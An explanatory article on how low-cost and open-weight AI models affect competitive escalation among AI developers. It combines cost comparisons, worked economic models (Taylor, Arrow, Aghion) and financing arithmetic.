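# How low-cost capable AI models affect competition among AI developers

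## Cheap models, frontier models and the meaning of competitive escalation

Artificial intelligence (AI) developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China, compete on capability and price. A frontier model is at or very near the highest capability available at the time. Low-cost capable models come close to that level and cost users far less per completed task. Their effect on competition became a prominent question in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's best model at mathematics and science for a small fraction of the price. Some observers expect cheap models to weaken the incentive to build more powerful systems, while others expect them to strengthen it or bring more developers into the competition.

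### Paying for a model and selling it

Before releasing a model, a developer spends a large sum on development, which covers chips and electricity for training, failed experiments, and staff. After release, it pays a running cost for every request, because each answer uses chips in a data centre. The gross margin is the share of revenue left after running costs, and the developer must recover its development spending from that margin.

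*Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) uses press reports and company statements to estimate what OpenAI earned and spent on GPT-5. Between August and December 2025, while GPT-5 was the flagship, OpenAI took in about $6 billion and spent about $4 billion on running its models, leaving about $2 billion, a gross margin of around 30 per cent. In the four months before the launch, it had spent about $5 billion on research and development. At that rate of profit, OpenAI would have needed ten months of sales to recover the research spending, but it replaced GPT-5 after four. The calculation is only illustrative, since research for one model also serves the next, but it shows why how long a model remains the flagship matters as much as the margin on each request.

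The margin also determines how much research a developer can finance from sales. *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters* points out that with a gross margin of 50 per cent, the chips that serve customers earn enough to pay for an equal number of chips for research. A developer whose computing needs triple every year needs more money than this provides and has to find the rest elsewhere.

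Businesses and programmers mostly use models through an API, which lets their software send requests to a model on someone else's computers, and they pay by the amount of text. Individuals often use a free version or pay a fixed monthly subscription, which leaves the developer to bear the cost of heavy use. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that free users accounted for 40 to 50 per cent of what OpenAI spent on answering requests in 2025.

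The remaining route is open weights, where the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that store what it learned in training) for anyone to download and run, whether or not it also publishes its data and code. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 this way in July 2026, and Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* page lists 11 providers that sell access to it. Few users could run it themselves, because its 2.8 trillion parameters (individual weights) are far too many for an ordinary computer. Its licence also restricts some commercial uses.

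Open weights are free only in a limited sense, because they replace only part of what a rival sells. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), Marco Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, argues that customers buy a service of which the weights are one ingredient. Taboga lists the others as software that calls the model repeatedly and handles its failures, tools such as web browsers, computing capacity, and contractual promises about security and uptime.

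### Why the price per token misleads

API providers charge by the token, a unit of text equal to about three quarters of an English word. They charge less for input, the text the customer sends, than for output, the text the model generates. Most recent models also reason at length before they answer, and customers pay for this reasoning as output even though they may never see it. *The Reasoning Tax (2026)* put reasoning's median share of the cost at 94.7 per cent across the reasoning runs it examined. The cost of a finished job is therefore the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens, and that number varies greatly between models.

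For example, Taboga compared Kimi K3's list prices in July 2026 with the cost of running each model through the same suite of tests, the Intelligence Index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis.

| Model and developer | Input price per million tokens | Output price per million tokens | Cost of the whole suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | $10.00 | $50.00 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | $5.00 | $25.00 | $3,753 |
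| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | $5.00 | $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | $3.00 | $15.00 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 (Zhipu AI) | $1.40 | $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | $2.00 | $6.00 | $640 |

K3's tokens cost 40 per cent less than Sol's on input and 50 per cent less on output, but running the suite cost only 29 per cent less. K3 must therefore have used between a fifth and two fifths more tokens, weighted by price. Artificial Analysis (2026) counted about 132 million output tokens for K3, which at $15 per million account for $1,980 of its $2,437 bill. Sol's entire bill would have covered at most 115 million output tokens.

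Two other pairs of models in the table rank differently by test cost than by list price. Opus 4.8 charges no more than Sol for input and less for output, yet cost 9 per cent more to test. Grok 4.5 charges more per token than GLM-5.2 but cost less to test. Such reversals are common. Moon (2026), in *The Price of Thinking*, cites a finding by Chen and colleagues that list prices gave the wrong cost order in about one in three of 336 comparisons. Open-weight models also needed 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones in an earlier comparison, Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*.

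The size of the saving also depends on the work. K3 cost an average of $0.94 per task on the same index, about 10 per cent less than Sol's $1.04. On long office assignments that end in a spreadsheet or presentation, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) recorded a cost of $10.57 per task for K3, more than for Opus 4.8. K3 averaged 83 rounds of work per assignment, compared with 50 for Sol. In October, *RobotWorld* (2026) found a much larger saving on robot-control tasks. It estimated that K3 cost $624, compared with $9,913 for OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra, despite using about twice as many tokens. The K3 figure is extrapolated from 57 of the 84 tasks.

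List prices also change. OpenAI later cut Sol's prices to $4 and $20, as its *GPT-5.6 Sol* page shows. At those prices, the July suite would have cost about $2,300 to $2,750 with the same token use, leaving K3 with little or no cost advantage.

Despite its reputation, K3 was therefore hardly a low-cost model in July 2026 compared with Sol, its closest rival. GLM-5.2 fits the description better at $0.32 per task, though it scored 51 on the index, compared with 57 for K3 and 59 for Sol. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost only $0.04 per task and scored 44. How much these gaps matter depends on the buyer's work, so no single number defines how close to the frontier a cheap model must be to threaten an expensive model's sales.

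### Three ways of being cheap and two ways of releasing

A model may be cheap to train. DeepSeek put the computing cost at about $5.6 million for R1's base model and about $294,000 for the later stage that taught it to reason. Taboga compares these sums with outside estimates of $79 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. DeepSeek's figure for the base model leaves out earlier research and trial runs, and analysts later questioned the company's claims. To the extent that training is cheap, more organisations can afford to build a model of R1's standard.

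A model may be cheap to run. R1 has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion at each step, which greatly reduces the computation needed for each answer. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* credits the company's savings to changes in its models, the systems that run them and the surrounding software. A developer that lowers its running costs can cut its prices and keep its margin.

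A developer may also lower its price by accepting a thin margin. Suppose serving a million tokens costs $2. At a price of $4 the gross margin is 50 per cent, and at $2.20 it is 9 per cent. The price falls by almost half although the technology has not changed, and the developer can raise the price again once it has won the customers it wanted.

Outsiders can rarely tell from price alone which of these they are looking at. Open weights allow a partial check, because any company with enough chips can host the model, and competition among hosts keeps its price near the cost of renting those chips. A developer that charges much less than the independent hosts of its own model is probably selling at a thin margin or a loss, unless it runs the model more efficiently than they do.

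How a developer releases a model matters separately from its price. OpenAI offers a small closed model, GPT-5.6 Luna, at $1 and $6 per million tokens, a fifth of Sol's original price. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) found that Luna equalled GLM-5.2's score at $0.21 per task, so closed models can be cheaper than open ones. OpenAI keeps Luna's weights, collects the revenue and can reprice or withdraw the model at any time. A developer that publishes weights gives up that control, because other companies can sell the model and other developers can study, modify and build on it. With a cheap closed model, other developers get only the outputs, though they can still train their own models on them, a practice known as distillation.

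### What counts as escalation

Competitive escalation occurs when developers respond to one another by spending more on new models, releasing models earlier or cutting the time for safety work. All three can be measured, some more successfully than others.

Spending is the most visible sign of competitive escalation. It includes research budgets and capital spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. Anthropic's October 2026 share prospectus disclosed computing contracts worth $630 billion. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that 70 per cent of that sum is non-cancellable, so Anthropic must pay it whether or not it uses the capacity. A developer with such commitments could lose revenue to a cheap rival long before its spending fell. Spending figures also do not separate training new models from serving customers of existing ones, because the same chips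 can do both.

Speed of release is the interval between one model and its successor, which for GPT-5 was four months. Counting launches alone can mislead, because some launches are at least as much about competing on price as about developing more powerful AI. In November 2026, for example, Artificial Analysis described Google as accelerating its releases with Gemini 4 Neon, which was slightly more capable than the model before it and about 17 per cent cheaper per task.

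Safety effort is the hardest to observe. It covers the weeks of testing before a launch, the staff and computing power set aside for that work, and the willingness to delay a model that fails. It also depends on what rivals do. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow frontier development only if the whole industry does.

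These measures can change in different directions. A developer that loses revenue to a cheap rival might spend less on its next training run while releasing a finished model sooner by cutting safety tests short. A richer developer might double its research budget and also test for longer. Haste also doesn't prove that hurrying is in anyone's interest. A post on the AI Impacts blog argues that developers can behave exactly as if they were in an arms race when going fast doesn't clearly serve even their selfish interests.

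### Two opposed claims

Some people think that cheap models slow escalation by reducing what developers can earn from expensive ones, since customers will pay more for a model only to the extent that it beats the cheap alternative. In the LessWrong post *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?*, jessicata (2024) argued from a simple economic model that better open models either reduce the incentive to train a more powerful closed one or leave it unchanged. By the summer of 2026, the business press was raising the same concern. Semafor reported that Anthropic's Fable cost roughly 50 times as much per token as DeepSeek's V4, and that some customers were saving up to 95 per cent by keeping premium models for complex tasks. An investor quoted in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* expected open models to take over 95 per cent of companies' requests in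 time. On this view, if the leading developers cannot charge premium prices, they will struggle to justify investing in their models, and the next generation will arrive later or be smaller.

Those who take the opposite view focus on everyone except the current leaders. Cheap models speed up diffusion, the spread of existing capabilities to more users, developers and countries. They also shorten the capability lag, the time before an ability first seen in a frontier model appears in a cheaper or open-weight one. *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models* states that open models have substantially lowered the barriers to entry. In one reply to jessicata, a reader imagined a government that had judged itself too far behind to compete. Its researchers learn from a newly released open model, come close to the state of the art, and persuade the government to spend far more on AI. Lost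 profits would not deter such a government much, since it wants AI for its security. Another reply described a developer that would prefer slower progress but also wants to own the best open model, so it brings its next release forward when a rival publishes a good one. A third reader added that company founders tend to believe they will succeed where others fail, so poor profit prospects may take a long time to discourage them, and in the meantime they will push their companies to stay ahead.

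## How a cheap rival changes the return on a better model

The claim that open models weaken the incentive to race is based on a calculation by Jessica Taylor, a former research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who posts on LessWrong as jessicata. She published it on 7 May 2024, eight months before DeepSeek released R1. In her model, a free rival can greatly reduce a developer's revenue without changing how much the developer would gain from building something better. Some innovation economists go further and argue that losing revenue on an existing product can make a company more eager to replace it.

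### A free model beside a paid one

Taylor supposes that a model that cost x to train gives a customer f(x) dollars of value a day. One company sells a closed model that cost y to train, and customers can also use a free model that cost less, x. Since the free model already gives them f(x), they will pay at most f(y) − f(x) a day for the closed one. If the company charges n identical customers that maximum for m days, its revenue is nm(f(y) − f(x)), which falls as the free model gets better.

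For example, a company that sells to 1 million customers for 300 days brings in $0.3 billion for every dollar of its daily price. Each customer values the free model at $4 a day, the company's current model at $10 and a possible upgrade at $12.

| | Revenue from current model | Revenue after upgrade | Gain from upgrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| No free model | $3.0 billion | $3.6 billion | $0.6 billion |
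| Free model worth $4 throughout | $1.8 billion | $2.4 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Free model improves from $4 to $11 after 100 days | $0.6 billion | $1.0 billion | $0.4 billion |

The free model cuts an established company's revenue by $1.2 billion whether or not the company upgrades, so the upgrade still adds $0.6 billion and the loss doesn't affect the decision to upgrade. The gain from an upgrade that costs z is nm(f(z) − f(x)) minus nm(f(y) − f(x)). The f(x) terms cancel, leaving nm(f(z) − f(y)).

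Total revenue does matter to a company that has no model yet. A newcomer with no closed rivals would earn $3.0 billion from the current model if there were no free model, but only $1.8 billion if there were one. If the current model cost $2 billion to build, the newcomer would therefore build it only if there were no free model.

The gain from upgrading shrinks only when the free model overtakes the one the company already sells. In the last row of the table, the company earns $6 a day per customer from its current model for 100 days and then nothing, because the free model has become better. With the upgrade, it earns $8 a day for 100 days and $1 a day for the remaining 200. The upgrade now adds $0.4 billion, so it is no longer profitable if it costs $0.5 billion. The gain falls because the free model reduces daily earnings per customer by $6 with the current model and by $7 with the upgrade.

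If the free model improved only to $9, the gain would stay at $0.6 billion. Each dollar of improvement between $10 and $12 reduces the gain by $0.2 billion. If the free model improves beyond $12, the upgrade earns extra money only in the first 100 days.

The timing of the improvement also matters. The $0.5 billion upgrade would still pay off if the $11 free model arrived after day 200. *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the best closed models about six months ahead of the best open-weight ones and says that gap has been stable for several years. That makes the 100-day assumption reasonable if the current model has already been on sale for about 80 days. But a free model would then also match the upgrade around day 180, reducing the gain to $0.28 billion. In this calculation, the incentive to upgrade depends more on how quickly free models follow than on how good they are today.

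The writer Dean Ball has made a related argument about Moonshot AI's Kimi model. According to *Open-source communism*, an essay criticising him, Ball considers capable open-weight models "decelerationist" because they would destroy the large developers' business model and make it harder for them to raise capital. The essay objects that he applies ordinary economic intuitions to a field that has not behaved like an ordinary market.

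### Testing the assumptions

Taylor acknowledges that her assumption of a single closed seller is unrealistic. Two companies with equally good models would undercut each other until the price approached zero. She suggests that this does not happen because models differ in what they do well, so each speciality can be treated as a small monopoly.

Sales data partly support her argument. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) tracked weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can change models by editing one line of text. A frontier model's share of revenue halved within 12 weeks of its launch period. Newer models from other developers took about four fifths of the lost share, while price changes on older models accounted for almost none of it. The share halved in nine weeks in programming and in seven months in role-play,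 but did not decline in translation. Specialities therefore exist, but no developer has a secure monopoly in programming, which makes up half of the marketplace's classified traffic. OpenRouter's customers can switch unusually easily, and the data do not include large companies with negotiated contracts.

With a second closed seller, the gain from upgrading depends on whether the two companies compete on price. Suppose each sells a model worth $10 a day to a customer. If they undercut each other fully, both earn nothing. The free model, worth $4, no longer affects the price because the customer's best alternative is the other closed model. A company that upgrades can then charge $2 a day and earn $0.6 billion. If the two companies instead avoid a price war, split the customers evenly and charge $6, each earns $0.9 billion. A company that then upgrades, keeps its half and charges $8 earns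 $1.2 billion. The price war wipes out existing revenue, but it doubles the gain from upgrading from $0.3 billion to $0.6 billion.

The assumption of identical customers also matters. Suppose half the customers do demanding work and value the free model, the current model and the upgrade at $4, $12 and $16 a day. The other half do simple work and value the three models at $4, $8 and $8. The averages are the same as before, but the company now has to choose one price for everyone.

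Without the free model, the company earns the most from its current model by charging everyone $8, which brings in $2.4 billion. The upgrade adds no revenue, because selling it to the demanding half at $16 also brings in $2.4 billion. Once the free model arrives, customers with simple work will pay at most $4 for the current model, which then earns $1.2 billion. The upgrade, sold to the demanding half at $12, earns $1.8 billion. The free model therefore raises the gain from upgrading from zero to $0.6 billion, because the company loses less revenue by giving up customers with simple work. This effect disappears if the company can sell both models at different prices, as OpenAI does with GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, because the upgrade then adds $0.6 billion with or without the free model.

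Taylor also assumes that the company collects the whole difference in value. If customers keep half of it, the upgrade adds $0.3 billion. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a provider that bargains over fees with the companies that use its model. The provider may invest less than would maximise the industry's profit, because it receives only part of the benefit. This result concerns safety investment, but the same logic applies to any improvement whose value the developer has to share.

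Finally, the calculation ignores running costs. Taylor expected these to be small compared with revenue, but they were about two thirds of OpenAI's revenue while GPT-5 was its flagship. Suppose it costs $1 a day per customer to run the free model, $3 to run the current closed one and $4 to run the upgrade. The free model now leaves the customer $3 better off. The company can charge $7 for the current model and $9 for the upgrade, keeping $4 and $5 after running costs. The upgrade therefore adds $1 a day per customer, or $0.3 billion. The upgrade's extra running cost reduces this gain, while the free model's running cost, like its value, affects both prices equally and so cancels out.

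### Objections from the post's readers

Several readers objected that developers want more than profit. One imagined a developer that would rather not advance the frontier as fast as possible. Without competition from open models, it would have no need to hurry. If open models came close to matching its own, it would advance as fast as it could, and if they caught up, it would go bankrupt.

Taylor answered that a penalty proportional to the company's lead over the free model would only scale down the company's revenue and would not change her conclusion. The reader agreed that the story needs some kind of threshold.

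A company that needs a minimum revenue to survive may have to upgrade when a free rival improves. Suppose the company in the example needs $1 billion and would otherwise prefer not to upgrade. When the free model is worth $4, the company's current model earns $1.8 billion, so the company can keep it. At $8, the current model earns $0.6 billion and the upgrade $1.2 billion, so the company has to upgrade. At $11, even the upgrade earns only $0.3 billion, which is less than the company needs.

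The economist Oliver Hart described a similar effect in 1983, in which competition makes managers work harder if they care more about their company's survival than its profits. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) points out that the effect disappears if managers care enough about money.

An approaching open model gives a developer a reason to release its next model sooner if customers who switch to the free model are slow to come back, because an early release keeps customers whom a later one would have to win again. The calculation alone gives no such reason, since each day of delay before the free model improves costs the company $2 per customer, the same as if no improvement were coming.

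The same reader noted that publishing a model reveals information about how to build one, which makes the next closed model easier to develop. This affects development costs, which Taylor had listed among her omissions. In the example, if the upgrade cost $0.35 billion instead of $0.5 billion, it would be profitable even if the free model improved to $11.

### A ceiling on what leaders can charge

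In *Three theses on AI value capture*, Garicano and Saa-Requejo apply similar reasoning to the whole industry. They argue that AI developers lack the protection earlier software companies had. Facebook users cannot easily leave because their friends are there, whereas a business that calls a language model can usually switch providers by changing a setting. Open-weight models therefore limit what frontier developers can charge. When Garicano and Saa-Requejo wrote, the most used Chinese model, MiniMax M2.5, cost $1.15 per million output tokens, compared with $25 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

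The most a developer can charge for a better model is the price of the cheap model plus whatever the extra capability is worth to the customer. A 22-fold price difference is consistent with this ceiling. If both models use the same number of tokens, a customer will choose Opus only if its advantage is worth at least $23.85 per million tokens. It may be worth that much for a difficult programming job but not for sorting emails. The ceiling therefore varies with the kind of work, and it falls as the cheap model improves.

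Garicano and Saa-Requejo also doubt that further capability is worth much to most organisations. A tax authority can already use AI to find suspicious returns, but its staff must still justify each adverse decision in law and deal with appeals. If Garicano and Saa-Requejo are right, the upgrade in Taylor's model might be worth $10.50 a day instead of $12. It would then add at most $0.15 billion, even if the free model never improved. They regard programming as a possible exception, and it is also where customers in the OpenRouter data move fastest to newer models.

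Yet they think each developer must still put every dollar it earns into the next training run, because the others will catch up if it stops. They compare this with EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s, spent its revenue on staying ahead and needed rescuing by 1980. Developers can therefore keep investing heavily under a price ceiling, at least until they run out of money.

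They propose that middle powers jointly fund an open model one or two steps behind the frontier to keep prices down. On Taylor's assumptions, if this model stayed behind the models the leaders already sold, it would lower their revenue but not change how much they gain from upgrading.

### Why competition can raise the return

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that a monopolist has a weaker incentive than a competitive industry to invest in an invention that lowers costs. The monopolist already makes a profit, and the profit from the invention partly replaces it. Economists call this the replacement effect.

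Suppose that customers buy 10 − p million tasks a year at a price of p dollars, and that each task costs $6 to run. A monopolist charges $8, sells 2 million tasks and makes a profit of $4 million. If an invention lowers the cost to $4, the monopolist cuts its price to $7, sells 3 million tasks and makes $9 million, so the invention is worth $5 million to it. In a competitive industry, the price before the invention is $6 and customers buy 4 million tasks. An inventor can license the invention to the sellers for $2 a task and earn $8 million.

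Under Arrow's argument, a cheap rival could encourage innovation by removing the profit that an established company is trying to protect. But Arrow assumed that the inventor can charge everyone who uses the invention. He set aside the problem of copying, and accepted that a monopolist might be better at keeping the benefits of its inventions. Copying is a serious problem for AI developers, since rivals can learn from published weights and train on a closed model's outputs.

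The result may also fail for new products. *Product Innovation Incentives* compares a monopolist that sells both the old and new products with an innovator that competes with a separate seller of the old product. In one of its models, the monopolist has the stronger incentive to innovate exactly when the new product has higher quality, as a more capable AI model would.

Aghion and colleagues explain why competition might encourage some companies to innovate and discourage others. A company's gain from innovating is its profit afterwards minus its profit before. Suppose a developer earns the following amounts, depending on its position relative to a rival.

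| | Behind | Level | Ahead | Gain from catching up | Gain from pulling ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft competition | 0 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Fierce competition | 0 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

Fierce competition reduces the profit of a developer that is level with its rival by 0.9, but reduces the profit of one that is ahead by only 0.4. A developer that is behind has no profit to lose. If a new model costs 0.8, then under soft competition a developer that is behind will build it to catch up, but one that is level won't. Under fierce competition, the level developer will build it and the one behind won't.

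The extra effort by companies that are level with each other is called the escape-competition effect. The discouragement of companies that are behind is called the Schumpeterian effect, after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who argued that companies innovate to earn monopoly profits.

### From two effects to an inverted U

To find out which effect dominates across an industry, Aghion and colleagues modeled two companies that are either level or one step apart. A leader earns π and a laggard earns nothing. Two level companies each earn a fraction ε of π, ranging from one half if they collude perfectly to zero if they compete fully on price. A level company therefore gains (1 − ε)π by pulling ahead, and a laggard gains επ by catching up.

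A company pays n²/2 for research that advances it at rate n, and a laggard also advances at rate h by copying. When neither company can do better by changing its research effort, each level company's research rate is k = √(h² + 2(1 − ε)π) − h, and a laggard's is √(h² + k² + 2π) − h − k. The following figures use π = 0.5 and h = 0.3.

| Fraction of a leader's profit that level companies earn (ε) | Research rate of each level company | Research rate of a laggard | Share of time with one company ahead | Total rate of advance, including copying |
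|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (collusion) | 0.47 | 0.38 | 58% | 0.785 |
| 0.275 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 67% | 0.804 |
| 0 (full price competition) | 0.74 | 0.24 | 73% | 0.790 |

As competition increases, total progress first rises and then falls. Companies that collude are level more of the time, and competition spurs companies to innovate when they are level. Under full price competition, one company is usually ahead, and progress depends on the one behind, which has less incentive to innovate. The rise and fall is small with these numbers, and with other numbers total progress only rises or only falls.

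This model assumes that whenever a leading company advances, its rival immediately learns to copy its previous technology, so a company that is already ahead does no research at all. This simplification matters a lot for AI. The prediction that competition makes leaders push harder applies to several companies sharing the lead, and is of little use for predicting what a developer far ahead of everyone else would do.

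The researchers tested the theory on 311 British companies in 17 industries between 1973 and 1994. They counted patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often, and measured competition by profit margins, treating thinner margins as a sign of more competition. As margins thinned, patenting rose and then fell, with a peak at an average margin of about 5 per cent. Innovation can itself change profits, so they also looked at changes in competition caused by privatisation, the European single market and action against monopolies, and still found an inverted U. More competitive industries also had wider technological gaps between companies, as the theory predicts. Research spending followed the same pattern as patents, but the sample was smaller and the result was not statistically significant.

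AI developers are hard to place on this curve. A developer with an operating loss has a negative margin, and on this measure that would count as more competition than is theoretically possible. But the loss might come from heavy research spending, even when the developer has considerable power over its prices.

Laggards do not always give up. Josh Lerner's 1997 study of the disk-drive industry found that companies behind the leader tended to innovate more. In its review of technology races, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) cites some theoretical models in which a laggard can leapfrog its rival. In the worked example, moving from soft to fierce competition cuts a laggard's gain from 1.0 to 0.1 if it can only catch up, but only from 1.6 to 1.2 if it can jump ahead.

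### Evidence and theory about AI markets

The OpenRouter data fit the conditions for the escape-competition effect fairly well, because a developer loses revenue if it doesn't improve its models and gains revenue for some time if it gets ahead. A frontier model that isn't improved keeps about 4 per cent of its original revenue share after a year. A developer's position lasts longer than any single model's. Zhang and colleagues estimate that when a release puts a developer ahead of the other leaders, its lead shrinks by roughly 40 to 50 per cent a year, and the revenue it gains carries over to its later models.

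However, a model can lose most of its market share without losing much revenue if the market is growing fast. Paid revenue on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier model's first year, so the median model still on sale at the end of that year earned only 8 per cent less than it had near the start. Its developer can therefore still have a profit to protect, which weakens the pressure to escape competition by building a better model. The study measures sales rather than research effort, so it cannot establish that developers responded by investing more.

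*Power Couple* (Gui and Dai, 2026) uses a model of AI and energy use to compare a single developer with two competing developers that first choose how capable to make their models and then set prices. Competition reduces the return on extra capability because the developers share the market and because each one's revenue rises more slowly with capability when both are improving. In a market of moderate size, this lower return makes them more sensitive to the cost of energy.

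In a large enough market, both developers still find it worthwhile to build the most capable models despite the lower return. In one of the paper's scenarios, this happens when the market's potential exceeds about $170 billion. Gui and Dai consider a market that large plausible because AI investment in the United States reached $286 billion in 2025, although investment is only a rough guide to what customers will eventually pay. Likewise, in Taylor's example, the company still goes ahead with a $0.5 billion upgrade if the gain from it falls from $0.6 billion to $0.55 billion.

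This economic model has no escape-competition effect because each developer chooses its capability once and has no existing profit from an older AI model. A developer that doesn't improve therefore has no profit to lose to competition.

### What decides which result applies

A cheap rival increases a developer's incentive to upgrade its model if the rival reduces the developer's earnings more without the upgrade than with it. In Taylor's basic case, the rival reduces both by $1.2 billion, so the incentive stays the same. When the free model is about to overtake the developer's current one, it reduces earnings more with the upgrade than without it, so the incentive falls. In the example of fierce competition, developers with equally good models lose more than a leader does, so the incentive rises.

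The same free model can produce each of these results as it improves. In the earlier example, two companies share the market evenly and avoid a price war. Each sells a $10 model, and one is considering the $12 upgrade.

| Daily value of the free model | Revenue without upgrading | Revenue after upgrading | Gain from upgrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $0.9 billion | $1.2 billion | $0.3 billion |
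| $10 | 0 | $0.6 billion | $0.6 billion |
| $11 | 0 | $0.3 billion | $0.3 billion |
| $12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the free model is worth $4 to a customer, companies can still profit from their existing closed models. If it is worth $10, nobody will pay for those models, and a company that upgrades can win every customer by charging just under $2. This is the only case in which a $0.5 billion upgrade is profitable. At $11, the free model also reduces the revenue from the next generation, and at $12 a company gains nothing by upgrading.

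With a single closed seller, the gain would start at $0.6 billion and never rise. The encouraging effect therefore occurs only if the cheap model can eliminate the profits that at least two developers near the front earn on their current models. The next model must also stay ahead of the free one long enough to recover its cost. The six-month gap between closed and open models leaves some room for this, but not much if a new model takes most of a year to pay for itself.

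Developers may also race for a position that is worth more than their current sales. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models developers that compete for a future commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. In the model, customer revenue along the way does not affect their choices. In an illustrative scenario, three competing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. If they all published their findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace they would have chosen jointly, taking 69 months.

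Open-weight releases are far from this ideal, because they often arrive months after the best closed models and developers can keep their data and methods private. Gan notes that delaying publication or never publishing some research gives the developer a head start and restores part of the contest.

Cheap models could also change the size of the prize or the number of developers competing for it. In Gan's formula, halving the prize's share of what the developers have at stake affects their incentives as much as making an early arrival half as decisive, and lengthens the period from 18 months to about 29. Adding a fourth developer shortens it to less than 15 months. The effect of adding a developer depends on how the risks from different developers add up, and under another assumption each developer may do less research as more join.

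## How thinner margins could reduce the money for the next model

Taylor's calculation leaves out how a company pays for an upgrade. In the worked example, the upgrade adds $0.6 billion with or without a free model, but the free model leaves the company $1.2 billion less to spend on building it. That makes no difference if investors will advance the money against the expected gain. If they won't, the company may have to give up an upgrade that would have paid for itself.

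### Two sources of money

A developer can pay for its next model with the gross profit left from its current one after salaries, marketing and other overheads.

The other source is investors, who supply money in return for a share of future profits, so the amount they will pay for a given share depends on the profits they expect. Suppose investors expect a developer eventually to earn $10 billion a year in profit and value it at 20 times that, or $200 billion. It can raise $10 billion by selling 5 per cent of itself. If cheap models lead investors to expect only $5 billion a year, the developer is worth $100 billion at the same multiple, and selling 5 per cent raises $5 billion. It could still raise $10 billion by selling 10 per cent, so a lower valuation makes raising money more expensive for the existing owners before it makes it impossible.

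In *Kimi K3: The open-weights escalation* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who used to build open models at the research institute Ai2, expects open-weight models to leave the leading developers with less profit to reinvest and to lower investors' estimates of what those developers will eventually be worth.

Outside money can cover a company's losses for a long time. Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI give the example of Uber, which accumulated a deficit of $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year. They add that even an unprofitable model can help a developer raise money, because it demonstrates progress and attracts customers. But investors judge future margins partly by current ones, so a price cut that reduces profits can also make them less willing to invest.

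Developers also have to order computing capacity before they know how much revenue it will bring. In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a company can go bankrupt if its growth forecast is off by just a year (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*). If revenue triples every year, as OpenAI's was doing, a year's delay leaves it at a third of the forecast. A cheap rival could therefore put a developer in serious trouble just by delaying its growth.

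### How a price cut changes the payback time

Suppose a model costs $5 billion to develop and brings in $1 billion a month. At a gross margin of 60 per cent, running it costs $0.4 billion a month and leaves $0.6 billion, so the developer recovers its $5 billion in 8.3 months.

A cheaper rival can reduce a developer's margins without taking many of its customers, because the developer may cut its own price to keep them. Patience (2026) makes this point in *Edition 15* about open-weight models, which he thinks can set prices without winning market share. In September 2026, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open model three index points behind the leading closed model, at 60 per cent of the price. To match that price, the closed model's developer would have to cut its own by 40 per cent.

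| | Monthly revenue | Monthly running cost | Monthly gross profit | Payback time | Gross profit in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original price | $1.0 billion | $0.4 billion | $0.6 billion | 8.3 months | $7.2 billion |
| Price falls by 40% | $0.6 billion | $0.4 billion | $0.2 billion | 25 months | $2.4 billion |
| Use also doubles | $1.2 billion | $0.8 billion | $0.4 billion | 12.5 months | $4.8 billion |
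| Running cost per token also halves | $1.2 billion | $0.4 billion | $0.8 billion | 6.3 months | $9.6 billion |

Suppose the developer has a 12-month lead over cheap rivals and earns nothing from the model after that. At the original price, it recovers its costs in less than nine months. After the price cut, it recovers less than half of those costs before the lead ends. If use doubles, it falls short by only $0.2 billion, and if the running cost per token also halves, it makes more than it did before the rival appeared.

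The 40 per cent cut takes away two thirds of the gross profit because running costs don't fall with it. Those costs also rise with use, as Stratechery's *Who’s Afraid of Chinese Models?* points out, so extra use helps less than it would for a conventional software company. In the example, use would have to triple to bring the monthly profit back to $0.6 billion.

If use doesn't change, the percentage fall in gross profit equals the percentage price cut divided by the gross margin. The same 40 per cent cut would halve the gross profit of a developer with a margin of 80 per cent. A developer with a margin of 30 per cent would start to lose money on every request, and twice as many requests would double the loss.

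A developer also cannot count on the outcomes in the last two rows of the table. Use may not double, since that depends on how customers respond to price. Lower running costs help less if rivals achieve them too and cut their prices again.

The next model is likely to cost more than the current one. Suppose it costs $15 billion and the developer spends all its gross profit from the 12 months on it. The developer would need another $7.8 billion from investors at the original price, or $12.6 billion after the price cut. It would have to raise the larger sum after its margin had fallen from 60 to 33 per cent.

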